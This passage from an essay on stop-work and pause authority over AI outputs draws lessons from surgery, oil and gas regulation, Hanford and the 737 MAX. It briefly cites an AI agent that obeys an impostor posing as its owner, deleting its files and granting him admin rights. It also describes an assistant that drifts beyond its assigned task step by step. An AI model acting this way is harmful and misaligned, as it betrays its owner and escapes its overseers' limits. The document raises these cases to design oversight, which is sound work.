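An AI system with a fifth of the faults saves the reviewers less than two hours, because most of their work comes from pauses on sound outputs. Their experience of the job also gets worse, since only about one pause in thirty finds a real fault, compared with about one in seven in the original case. Perez warns that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely requires intervention, and automation bias may make them even more likely to accept the next output. Giving staff better information, so that they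 stop fewer sound outputs, reduces the review workload more than improving the AI system does.

The 15.6 hours also excludes the initial look at each output. If someone spends 30 seconds on each of the 2,000 outputs, that adds almost 17 hours, for a total of about 32. The employer would need four people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Even then, paused outputs won't arrive at even intervals. If five reach one reviewer together, the last waits 80 minutes for its review to start.

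The first look is essential, as the threshold from the previous example shows. Assume that every faulty output would cause the full million-dollar loss. Before the first look, each output has a 0.5% chance of being faulty. This is above the 0.25% threshold, so under the formula all 2,000 would seem to need a full review, which would take 667 hours a day. After the first look, only three faults remain among the roughly 1,950 outputs that staff have let through, a rate of about 0.15%. This is below the threshold, so the employer can reasonably release those outputs.

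This holds only while the staff stay attentive. If tiredness cuts the share of faults they notice from 70% to 40%, about 0.31% of the outputs they let through are faulty, which is above the threshold again. An employer that can't afford enough reviewers to keep attention high should reduce the number of outputs or restrict the AI system to work that somebody can easily correct. Adding another approval screen for the same tired people would probably make things worse.

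### Scheduled pauses in surgery

Hospitals have tried scheduled pauses on a large scale, with mixed results. Under the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, the operating team stops three times: before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The first two stops come just before steps that are hard or impossible to reverse. At the "time out" before incision, the team confirms members' names and roles, the patient's identity, and the planned procedure, and checks whether the patient has had any necessary antibiotics in the past hour. These stops are hold points, so their results provide little evidence about whether workers will call a halt on their own.

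*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania, India, Canada and the United States. The researchers recorded the outcomes of 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist at each hospital over one week to one month, and then followed 3,955 more patients. The share of patients who died in the hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

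The study compared results before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, with no control hospitals. Other changes could explain part of the gain, although the researchers kept the study under a year to limit this. The checklist introduced what Haynes and colleagues call a "formal pause in care", but three hospitals also changed where staff gave antibiotics. At one hospital, the proportion of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Better use of antibiotics seems more likely than the pause alone to explain much of that fall.

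A much larger test followed in Ontario, where hospitals introduced checklists between June 2008 and September 2010 in response to the province's plan to require public reporting of checklist use from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a modest benefit, of up to a 20% reduction in the odds of death, but are hard to reconcile with a reduction by half.

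Ontario's patients may have had less to gain. About 60% of the procedures there were outpatient, compared with about 10% in the earlier study. But Urbach and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths among inpatients or emergency patients, who faced much higher risks, so the mix of patients is at best a partial explanation.

Another possibility is that many teams filled in the form without doing the checks. Ontario hospitals reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010, but they were reporting on themselves. The Hospitalist published remarks by Dr. Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial on the study, under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. More recent evidence makes that doubt look reasonable. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026)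 compared records with video from 212 procedures at one center. On average, staff recorded completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but the video showed that they completed 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time out.

How hospitals introduced the checklist may also matter. Ontario did not require formal team training, and Urbach suggested in HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed* that a mandate may not achieve what motivated hospitals achieve on their own. His team also considered the possibility that the earlier studies had exaggerated the benefit. People may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and journals are more likely to publish successes. Haynes and colleagues had found similar results whether or not study staff were in the operating room, but everyone at their hospitals knew about the project.

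When the Ontario study appeared, nobody had shown a benefit in a randomized trial. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported one from Norway. The researchers introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where the team used all three parts of the checklist. The drop was 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4 when the researchers included operations where teams had skipped some or all of it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance. The trial is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it had only five groups to randomize, and orthopedic patients made up a much larger share after the change. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for that larger share.

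Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in a later analysis of part of the same trial, *Causal analysis of World Health Organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality*. They found that after the checklist was introduced, more patients received antibiotics before the incision (63.1%, up from 54.5%) and more had warming blankets. Surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. The changes in care look too small to explain a halving of infections by themselves, so better teamwork or another, unmeasured factor may have contributed.

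The wider research is also divided. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site, summarizes a review of 25 studies in which complications fell in hospitals with few resources but apparently not in developed countries. The Norwegian trial is an exception. The studies suggest that a scheduled pause can reduce harm when it prompts people to take a useful step they would otherwise have missed, and they take it.

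An employer placing a pause before an AI output takes effect can apply this directly, although the evidence comes from a different kind of work. A clerk who has to compare the bank details on an invoice with those from an earlier payment may find a fraud in time to stop the payment, whereas an "Are you sure?" button doesn't prompt any specific check. The employer should also check whether the clerk makes the comparison, since a completed form is weak evidence of it. Each extra check also takes time. *Safety of surgery*, a review of research on the checklist, notes that checklists often increase the workload of surgical staff.

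### When waiting is the danger

Pausing a supplier's payment for an hour does little harm. When a patient has sepsis or an intruder is copying a hospital's records, each minute of delay may add to the harm. The same formula applies, but *c* now grows with time, which limits how long a pause can be worthwhile.

Suppose an AI output has a 5% chance of causing $1,000,000 in harm, and a pause would avert 80% of that harm. The pause then saves an expected $40,000. If starting it costs $2,000 and each minute of delay does another $2,000 of damage, the pause costs more than it saves after 19 minutes. A 20-minute review would be slightly too long, even though a 5% chance of harm is well above the level that justified a pause in the earlier example. For urgent work, the employer has to make the review faster or find a way to act during it.

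Often only part of the recommended action is doubtful. In Henderson, Adam Hart objected to giving a patient a large volume of fluid, not to treatment itself. A hospital could let a nurse hold the fluids while the rest of the sepsis treatment goes ahead and a physician comes to the bedside. Similarly, a company that suspects an intruder might cut off one account at once and let someone who knows what depends on the network decide whether to shut it all down.

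Some urgent steps are easy to reverse. If an AI system calls a rapid response team and the patient turns out to be fine, the team can return to its other work, so it makes more sense to let the call go out and allow bedside staff to cancel it than to require approval first. If false calls become frequent, the team will have less time for other patients, and the hospital should reconsider whether to require approval.

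The employer also has to decide in advance what happens when the reviewer doesn't answer. A payment can stay on hold if nobody responds, but a rapid response team should still go to the patient. A nurse who doubts the treatment of a patient in rapid decline may have no safe default, because giving the treatment and withholding it could both be fatal. The hospital then needs a second physician whom the nurse can call if the first doesn't answer within a set limit of a few minutes.

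## Who may stop what, and on what evidence

After finding the right place for a pause, an employer still has to write down who may use it. The rule must settle four things: who holds the authority, how far it reaches, what trigger is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Perez treats the first two together, asking who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection. All four choices depend on one another. An employer can safely let anyone hold a single payment on a vague suspicion, but it probably wouldn't want a new hire to shut down the whole accounting system on the same evidence.

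### An offshore rule and a refinery rule

Two American rules for oil and gas workers differ on who may stop what, and on what evidence. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling in US federal waters, adopted its rule in 2013 after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The current text is in sections 250.1930 and 250.1931 of the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR, *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, 2026). California's rule, section 5189.1 of the state's workplace safety regulations, took effect in 2017 after the Chevron Richmond fire and applies only to petroleum refineries. Perez describes its shutdown provisions.

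| | Offshore rule | California refinery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | All personnel, including contracted workers | Any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one |
| What they may stop | The task or activity that creates the danger | Part or all of a refinery process |
| Trigger | "Imminent risk or danger" of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm | A "process safety hazard" |
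| Whose knowledge is enough | Any worker's | Any employee's to recommend, the qualified operator's to order |

Under the offshore rule, an apprentice can stop work led by a drilling supervisor. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way.

In California, the employee can only propose a shutdown, and the operator decides whether it happens, probably because a badly executed shutdown is dangerous. The operator running the unit is also likely to know its condition better than a manager elsewhere. Federal rules also assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". Perez sees the California provision as a response to the gap this leaves, because without it the employee best placed to notice a hazard might have only the right to refuse the work.

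A recommendation is weaker than a stop because the person who receives it can reject it. In Henderson, Adam Hart's warning about the fluids was in effect a recommendation, and the charge nurse rejected it.

BSEE explained its choices in the preamble to the rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (Federal Register, 2013). Some commenters wanted stop-work programs to remain voluntary and pointed out that workers in past accidents had hesitated to use them for fear of reprisal. BSEE replied that a mandatory program was necessary to make all personnel aware of their responsibility. This is a good reason to cover everyone, but it only partly answers the comment, because workers can know their responsibility and still be afraid to act on it.

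Section 250.1931 requires the company operating the facility to identify one person with "ultimate work authority", the power to make final decisions about work there, including when stopped work may resume. Everyone must always know who this person is, even when the role passes to someone else. If a drilling rig is working over a fixed platform, one person must have authority over both. BSEE added this requirement after commenters said the draft had ignored such joint operations, in which two people could otherwise give conflicting orders.

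The two sections complement each other. Many people can start a pause, so work can stop before a manager notices the danger. Workers also know whose assurance counts, because only one person can end the pause.

### How far a stop should reach

Authority to stop one's own task is the easiest kind to grant because it disrupts little and requires nobody else to agree, but the supervisor can give the task to another worker. A worker with authority over other people's tasks can stop the reassigned task too. This broader authority also lets people act on dangers they notice because they are outside the job, though some will misunderstand what they see. BSEE limited the resulting disruption by tying the authority to the specific task or activity that poses the danger, which, according to the Federal Register preamble, would not usually mean the whole facility.

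Sometimes a stop must cover more than one task. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause. Perez notes that the problem was a design flaw shared by every plane of that type. By contrast, when the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in 2010, a federal court blocked it, faulting the government for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second order to the same effect.

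An AI system can resemble either case. If an invoice lists the wrong bank account because a supplier mistyped it, a clerk needs to hold only that invoice. If five unrelated invoices show the same strange error the morning after an update, the fault may lie in the model, and every other invoice it has processed since the update is suspect. The person stopping the work therefore has to judge whether other outputs are likely to share the cause.

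A wider stop also needs someone who knows what depends on the system. This suggests using the offshore approach for a single output and the Californian approach for the whole system. Anyone could hold an output immediately, while a request to shut everything down would go to a named person who can judge the consequences. The employer should set a deadline for that decision, and if the person misses it, the system switches to a fallback that someone has already checked.

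The named person may still be unable to stop everything. Perez points out that the model's developer, the company using it and the cloud operator can each stop part of an AI agent's activity, but none can stop all of it. An employer can put one person in charge of its own workflow, much as the offshore rule does for a rig and a platform. To stop activity outside that workflow, that person will need contracts that oblige suppliers to act on request and a phone number that someone answers at night.

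### Whose knowledge counts

Anyone can see a sleeve stuck in an escalator, but recognizing that a reactor is overheating takes training. On a railway, both kinds of knowledge matter, because a passenger may smell smoke that the driver can't, while the driver knows where the train can safely stop. Perez argues that knowledge about AI systems is more fragmented. Hospitals and banks often encounter a problem before the developer does, but they cannot inspect the model and must rely on the developer's account of it.

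An employer can therefore reasonably expect workers to say what they saw, but would be asking too much if it required them to show that the model had made a mistake or explain why it had. "This supplier's bank account is in a different country from last month" is a good enough reason to hold a payment, even if the supplier turns out to have moved.

BSEE likewise replaced the term "apparent violation" with "possible violation" for workers' reports of unsafe conditions, and explained in the Federal Register that workers need not know whether anyone had broken a specific legal requirement. A report should still give BSEE a reasonable basis for judging whether a violation or hazard exists. The same standard would suit holds on AI outputs. Workers would need a reason beyond disliking the software, but would not have to investigate it.

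Expert knowledge matters more once the output is on hold, because someone then has to decide whether the concern is justified and perhaps whether a wider stop would be safe. An employer that requires an expert's agreement before the hold begins loses the benefit of the worker who was present and noticed the problem.

A person who notices a problem also needs a way to act on it. Perez imagines an AI agent that overheats a connected oven while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. An office worker who is allowed to stop an AI output but has only a read-only login is in much the same position. By contrast, railway rules from 1898 allowed gatekeepers as well as drivers to signal danger on the line, and required all of them to carry the explosive charges for doing so.

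Letting anyone give any kind of stop command can also let impostors do damage. In one documented case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges. An employer can accept a hold on one output from almost anybody, because a false one usually delays work by only a few minutes. But it should verify the identity of anyone who tries to shut down the system, release a held output or change permissions.

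### Triggers for a doubtful output

"Imminent danger" describes a load swinging above a crew well. It is much less useful to someone reading an AI recommendation that seems slightly wrong, because the screen may look the same whether the recommendation is sound or disastrous.

The offshore definition is broader than the phrase suggests. It covers any condition, activity or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause" the listed harms, and it doesn't specify how soon they must occur. But a worker who remembers only the word "imminent" may wait for the danger to become obvious. The listed harms also leave out financial loss and unfair treatment, such as a wrongly refused benefit. Few people would say that harm with a one-in-400 chance "could reasonably be expected", though in the earlier example a pause was already worthwhile at those odds.

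Commenters wanted BSEE to narrow the trigger further, to risks that were both imminent and significant, arguing that most offshore work involves some danger. BSEE declined, partly because it is hard to quantify when a risk is significant. It also said that operators had flexibility to decide which activities and risks their programs should address. BSEE's refusal seems sensible, because a worker can often recognize the kind of harm at stake without being able to estimate its probability.

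For AI outputs, the employer can go further and list things that workers can observe.

| Trigger | Example | What the employer has to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Input outside the approved range | A dosing system that the hospital tested on adults receives a child's record | A list of the conditions the system is approved for |
| Conflict with an instrument | The system recommends filling a tank that the gauge shows as full | A separate reading that the worker can see |
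| Unexplained change after a model update | Similar insurance claims begin to get different answers | Notice of every update, and past cases for comparison |
| No way to check in time | The output takes effect in two minutes, and checking it takes ten | A known hold time and a safe fallback |

The offshore regulations in the eCFR require operators to record acceptable upper and lower limits, where applicable, for quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow. An employer could set an approved range for the inputs to an AI system in the same way. If the Henderson hospital had approved its standard sepsis treatment only for patients with working kidneys, Hart could have pointed to the limit instead of winning an argument. However, whoever writes the limits has to anticipate problems such as kidney failure, and some dangerous cases combine inputs that are each within range.

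When an output conflicts with an instrument, the worker may hold the output until someone explains the disagreement, even without knowing which is right. That explanation should rest on a new observation, such as a reading from a second gauge. Staff at DuPont's La Porte plant relied on a familiar explanation instead.

Model updates often get too little attention. The offshore regulations require companies to review changes to equipment, procedures, staff, materials and operating conditions before making them, and to train the people affected before starting up the changed operation. They exempt "replacement in kind", such as a new part with the same performance capabilities as the old one. An updated AI model can look like such a replacement because the product's name and screen stay the same, even though its answers change. The employer should therefore test the new version on past cases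 before relying on it. A worker who doesn't know about an update is unlikely to connect it to a strange result.

The last trigger applies when nothing seems wrong but nobody has time to check. If this happens every day, the work is badly designed, and the employer should redesign it instead of relying on holds.

None of these triggers reliably catches a problem that builds up slowly. Perez describes an AI assistant that drifts beyond its assigned task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step justifies a stop. Somebody has to review the pattern across steps, for example by checking each week how often the assistant used a tool it had rarely needed before.

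A list of stop-work triggers can discourage people from raising problems that aren't on it. The employer can avoid this by requiring workers to stop when a listed trigger occurs and letting them use their judgment about other specific concerns. This also protects workers from blame after an accident, because they know in advance which visible events require them to stop.

The employer should test the triggers on past outputs before adopting them. If 3% of 2,000 daily outputs fall outside the approved range, staff will have 60 holds a day, which take 20 hours to review at 20 minutes each. At that rate, staff will soon release holds without reading them. Either the range is too narrow or the company is using the system for work it was not approved for.

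### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has two provisions on stopping "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to supply these systems in a form that lets human overseers interrupt them and bring them to "a halt in a safe state". Article 26(5) requires deployers, the organizations using the systems, to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. A deployer that has "reason to consider" that using a system as instructed may present a risk must suspend that use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

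"Reason to consider" a risk is a much lower threshold than imminent danger, and it suits a doubtful AI output fairly well. But Article 26(5) places the duty on the organization. Neither article gives a clerk the power to stop the system if the employer has not assigned the clerk to oversee it, however good the clerk's evidence.

Perez finds that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence or with what expertise, and doesn't define a safe state. Deployers have no independent way to find the risks they are supposed to act on, because they monitor the system against instructions that the provider writes. Public authorities can restrict or recall a dangerous system, which may include disabling its use, but none has the power to use the built-in stop.

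Other countries use different triggers. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, which would exclude purely financial harm. Vietnam's general rule requires developers and providers to act after a serious incident, when someone may already have been hurt. For everyday work, the European trigger seems better than either, provided the employer decides who applies it.

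An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, gave European employers more time to prepare for the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which would otherwise have applied from August 2. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), provider and deployer obligations now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those embedded in regulated products. The earlier date matters most for AI systems that direct staff. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists task allocation and employee monitoring among the uses subject to that date.

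The new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). However, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterward. Separate rules apply to systems intended for public authorities. A company that buys a scheduling system in 2026 and leaves its design alone might therefore never have to meet these requirements. It would need its own rule if it wanted staff to be able to stop the system.

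### A model clause

The clause below combines the choices above for a task where an AI system recommends or starts the next step. The "duty controller" is a named person on each shift with final authority over the work.

Anyone working on this task, including contractors, trainees and remote staff, may hold an AI output without approval if they have a specific reason to think it could cause injury, environmental damage, serious financial loss or unfair treatment. They do not have to prove that the output is wrong. They must hold an output if they see that its input is outside the approved range, that it conflicts with an instrument, that the system's behavior has changed without explanation since an update, or that nobody can check the output before it takes effect. Everyone must respect a hold immediately. The person running the task brings it to the safe state in the work plan, or follows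 the plan's alternative if waiting is more dangerous. Only the duty controller may release a hold, and the employer will not penalize anyone for an honest hold. Anyone may also ask the duty controller to stop the whole system. If the controller does not answer within five minutes, the system switches to its written fallback.

The five minutes are only an example. A hospital may need a shorter limit, and an accounts department could manage with a longer one.

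Suppose an agency clerk checks invoices for the company and notices that a supplier's bank details have changed. The stop-work clause covers her as a contractor, just as the offshore rule covers contracted workers, but her supervisor also works for the agency and may tell her to let the payment go through. The offshore regulations require the operator and contractor to document an agreement on safety practices before work begins, and the company should likewise put the clause in its contract with the agency. It should also check how it pays the agency. If the agency earns a fee for each completed invoice, every hold reduces its income, and it will probably complain to the clerk. If her account only lets her view invoices, she needs a hold button or a number to call.

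A technician in her second week at a water treatment plant sees an AI recommendation to add more chlorine, but her handheld meter shows that the level is already too high. Under the second paragraph, she must hold the output even though she doesn't know which reading is correct. Her supervisor says the meter always reads high. He may well be right, but he can't release the hold himself, so he has to give the duty controller evidence, such as a reading from another meter.

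The clause helps her less if the recommendation just seems odd to her. A novice may be right to be suspicious but unable to give a specific reason. At this plant, where a few minutes' delay would usually do little harm, the employer could let trainees hold an output long enough to ask a colleague. If she suspects every recommendation is wrong, she can ask for a shutdown but can't order one. This is probably the right limit, because stopping all dosing could make the water unsafe in a different way.

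The stop-work clause is weakest when one operator watches six unstaffed pumping stations from a distant control room. If she puts an instruction to open a valve on hold, a broken connection may keep the hold from reaching the station. The software should confirm that each hold has taken effect, and the station's own equipment should switch to its fallback if it loses contact. She also may not know whether a repair crew is beside the pump, and if one is, the usual safe state could injure someone.

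BSEE faced a similar problem with unmanned offshore facilities. A commenter suggested that the person with ultimate work authority could be off site, but BSEE insisted on someone on site. A company can't easily keep such a person at six pumping stations that are empty most of the time. But it can transfer the duty controller's role to a member of the repair crew whenever a crew arrives, and make sure the control room operator knows about the change before anyone touches the pump.

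## From the stop to the restart

The model clause lets one person, the duty controller, release a hold, but it doesn't specify what must happen before the release. A full pause has nine steps. Someone says stop, and the crew brings the work to a safe state, tells the people affected and preserves the evidence. Somebody then assesses the concern, corrects the fault, authorizes the restart, records what happened and reports back to the person who called the stop. A clerk and a manager might do all of this in ten minutes for a doubtful invoice, while it took 20 months for the Boeing 737 MAX.

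SLAC's procedure has 22 numbered steps. The table shows who does what after someone stops work because of an imminent danger, and a common way each stage can go wrong.

| Stage | At SLAC, after an imminent-danger stop | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say stop | The worker who sees the danger warns anyone at risk and asks for a halt in a way that creates no new hazard | The worker hints, and the others take it for a comment |
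| Make safe | The area or building manager checks the equipment and uses locks, barricades or warning labels as needed | The halted equipment was holding something else in check |
| Tell those affected | The supervisor reports the stop and notifies the department head, and the news goes up to the laboratory director | Managers know about the stop, but the next shift doesn't |
| Preserve evidence | No separate step, though the supervisor starts an incident investigation if the hazard has already caused injury or damage | Someone cleans up, or runs the machine again to see what happens |
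| Assess | The supervisor addresses the "extent of condition", meaning whether the same problem exists elsewhere | A familiar explanation ends the inquiry |
| Correct | The supervisor updates the safety controls and the written analysis or procedure for the job | The correction covers only the case that someone reported |
| Authorize the restart | Three people concur, an associate laboratory director authorizes, and the area manager releases | A supervisor who is behind schedule restarts the job alone |
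| Record | The department head keeps the completed form for 90 days | Nobody can find the record when the fault returns |
| Report back | No step requires it | The person who stopped sees the work running again and never learns why |

### From the halt to the correction

Halting before explaining, as SLAC requires, makes sense when an argument could outlast the time available.

Making the work safe may mean letting part of it finish. When the US aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX, Perez notes, planes already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing". Sometimes the work can continue by a safer method. *Work Continues at Hanford Tank Farms Following Stop Work Order* (Weapons Complex Monitor, 2016) describes a stop at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, which the contractor honored by requiring everyone in the area to use supplied-air respirators.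 *Hanford Contractor, Labor Group Sign MOU on Stop Worker Order* (Weapons Complex Monitor, 2016) reports that the contractor and a union council signed an agreement to lift the stop about seven weeks later.

People who could restart the work by accident have the greatest need to hear about a stop. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide from the North American union United Steelworkers, makes supervisors responsible for clearing unnecessary people from the area and keeping others out. Before work restarts, everyone affected on every shift should learn what has changed and how it alters their job.

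Evidence can disappear within minutes, often because someone tidies up to be helpful. The union suggests photographing the hazard. On SLAC's *Stop Work Form* (2025), the supervisor records the hazard "as stated by individual initiating stop work" and puts other observations in a separate box. This keeps the worker's report apart from the supervisor's interpretation, which may be wrong.

Sometimes a simple check is enough to assess the concern. In August 2018, work stopped at one of Hanford's radioactive waste storage areas on a Friday because a newly discovered hole might have weakened an underground tank. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Stop-Work Order Lifted in Hanford Tank Farm* (2018), a camera lowered into the hole showed it was only three feet deep, and most work resumed on Monday. The concern was reasonable, and the inspection resolved it better than a manager's assurance could have.

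Another Hanford case shows what can happen when a restart comes too soon. In December 2017, a stop at the Plutonium Finishing Plant began on a Wednesday and ended in time for demolition on Friday. That night, radioactive contamination turned up outside the demolition zone, and the contractor ordered another stop on Sunday, according to ExchangeMonitor's *New Stop Work Order Issued at Hanford Plant Following Contamination Spread* (2017).

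A staged restart limits the damage if the correction fails. ExchangeMonitor's *CH2M OK’d to Ramp Up Work at Hanford Plutonium Plant* describes the same contractor getting clearance to resume only lower-hazard operations. An employer restarting an AI system could likewise begin with outputs that are easy to undo.

### Who may release the work

SLAC requires five signatures to restart work after an imminent-danger stop. The department head, a safety coordinator and the chief safety officer each confirm they are satisfied with the updated controls. An associate laboratory director then authorizes the activity, and the manager of the area or building releases it. The supervisor who approved the original job prepares the paperwork but can't restart the work alone.

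If the danger isn't imminent, the supervisor resolves the problem, re-authorizes the work if necessary and obtains a new release if the rules require one. The form is required only if a senior manager asks for it. This is sensible for problems such as a missing label or an unclear instruction, which are too minor to justify five signatures.

Whether the danger is classed as imminent determines who controls the restart. The two workers discuss the question first, but the supervisor then decides. A supervisor who classes the danger as imminent gives up that control, while one who doesn't may be able to resume the job within minutes, so a busy supervisor has a reason to choose the milder category. An employer could remove this incentive by letting the person who stopped the work set the category and allowing only someone outside the job to lower it.

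Anyone involved in the process who thinks a restart is unjustified can appeal to the associate laboratory director and the chief safety officer. Both have already signed the form, so the person appealing is asking them to reverse their own decision. It would be better to appeal to someone who had not signed.

The 90-day limit on keeping forms would also be too short for many AI systems. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone's benefit claim, that person may not discover the error for a year. The United Steelworkers guide recommends a form for every stop, including those resolved quickly, and a database for finding trends. Recording the quick stops matters because five clerks who each spend two minutes correcting the same kind of error may not realize the others have seen it too.

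### Ontario's two stages

When a worker and a supervisor disagree about whether work is safe, the supervisor will usually win unless someone else can decide. Ontario's process for refusing unsafe work lets someone else decide. The Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Right to refuse or to stop work* describes the process in two stages.

The first stage takes place inside the company. The worker reports the refusal and stays in a safe place nearby. The employer or supervisor must investigate immediately, with the worker and a workers' representative present. If this resolves the concern, the worker goes back to the job.

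If the worker still has reasonable grounds to think the work is dangerous, the second stage begins and either side notifies a government inspector, who investigates in consultation with both and gives a written decision. If the inspector finds that the work is unlikely to endanger anyone, the worker is expected to return. Otherwise, the inspector typically orders the employer to fix the hazard.

While waiting for the inspector, the employer may offer the refused task to another worker. It must tell that person, with a worker representative present, that a colleague refused the work and why. Otherwise, an employer could get around a refusal by finding someone who hadn't heard about it. The second worker has the same right to refuse.

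If a similar rule had applied in Henderson, any nurse asked to take over from Adam Hart would have heard about the catheter, though Ontario itself limits refusals in health care. Software can bypass a refusal by accident, for example when a clerk rejects an AI recommendation and the program passes the case to the next available clerk. The second clerk's screen should show the rejection and the reason for it.

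Outside decisions on a stoppage can come fairly quickly. When a safety representative suspends work in Sweden, the Swedish Work Environment Authority normally inspects the workplace on the same or the following day and sometimes decides by telephone, according to its *Suspension of work by safety representatives*. Many AI outputs take effect too soon to wait for an inspector, so an employer could put a reviewer from another department on call. That person shouldn't have chosen the AI system or be responsible for meeting its production targets.

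### Whether the person who stopped should have a veto

In Ontario, an inspector can overrule a worker who refuses a task by deciding that the work is safe. Certified members of a workplace's joint health and safety committee have a separate, stronger right to stop work. If one member representing workers and one representing the employer agree that a legal violation is creating serious and urgent danger, they can direct the employer to stop. Only those members or an inspector may cancel the direction.

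At Hanford, a worker who stops a job has a limited veto over restarting it. Under the Department of Energy's *Stop Work* (2010), the manager and the employee who stopped the work must agree on what to do before it resumes. If they can't, the stop remains in place and the decision passes to company management and a union safety representative, who must also agree. Before work restarts, the manager must report back to the employee, or to safety representatives if the employee is on vacation or has gone home. The procedure has since been revised, but the Department of Energy's *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* (2013) still entitles workers to have a concern addressed before they take part in the work.

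ExchangeMonitor's *Stop Work Order Resolved at Hanford Tank Farm* describes how one union employee stopped some of the work in the tank farms late on a Monday afternoon over concerns about controls on beryllium, a metal that can cause lung disease. Managers met the employee on Tuesday, and the stop ended by mid-afternoon. The case shows that one worker can use a veto without shutting down a large site, though a single case can't establish how often people agree this quickly.

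Some union contracts go further. The United Steelworkers guide quotes an agreement at Chevron Phillips Chemical that requires a "consensus to resume" among the people affected. At the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, the union can take a dispute straight to an arbitrator, and the worker stays off the job in the meantime. By contrast, SLAC's form has no signature line for the person who stopped the work. Jefferson Lab's *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* requires the supervisor to discuss the resolution with whoever identified the hazard, while a senior manager issues the written authorization to restart.

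Customers can also have a veto over restarting work. When the Department of Energy itself stopped work under one Hanford contract, the contractor could restart only after the department gave verbal direction.

The main argument for giving a worker a veto over the restart is that the person who stopped the work knows exactly what caused the concern and can often tell whether the correction addresses it. A manager who is losing production has a reason to accept a weak explanation. But a worker who can recognize a danger may be unable to judge the repair. A veto can also expose the worker to pressure, because colleagues waiting to resume will know who hasn't agreed. Hanford partly addresses this by letting a safety representative act for a worker who wants to remain anonymous.

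Hanford's arrangement seems the best of these. The worker can prevent a supervisor from dismissing the concern, but cannot hold up the site indefinitely if other responsible people find that the danger has gone. For an AI system, the decision on whether to restart also needs a deadline, with the fallback running until someone decides.

### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after its second crash. The first was on October 29, 2018. The problem, which could push the plane's nose down, involved flight-control software, a sensor and how pilots interacted with both. The grounding came late, but the conditions for ending it are a useful model.

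The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) lists what the 72 US-registered planes needed when the regulator lifted the ban on November 18, 2020. Each needed new flight-control and display software to address the flaw the planes shared, along with wiring changes and revised crew procedures. To check whether each plane was ready, its operator also had to test the sensor system and conduct an "operational readiness flight".

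In the order lifting the ban, the FAA (2020) required these corrections "before further flight". Airlines also had to train their pilots and carry out maintenance. As Aerospace Manufacturing and Design explained, the FAA still had to approve each US airline's revised training program, so lifting the ban did not immediately return any planes to service.

Perez points out that the grounding order set no date for the return and did not make it depend on completing the accident investigation. The return depended on proof that the risk had been removed. This approach suits AI systems, since even their developers may be unable to explain fully why one produced a bad output. An employer can still test whether a corrected system handles the failed case and others like it. The employer should also avoid promising a restart by a set time, because that will put pressure on the testers.

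AI rules have no equivalent sequence. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume. However, Anthropic's Fable 5 model did return in stages in 2026 after a government order.

### Pausing AI-assisted work

The first step is usually to cancel the AI system's queued actions. Staff need a list, drawn up in advance, of every place where an action could be waiting, including other companies' software. If the system has already sent an action, they should tell whoever received it.

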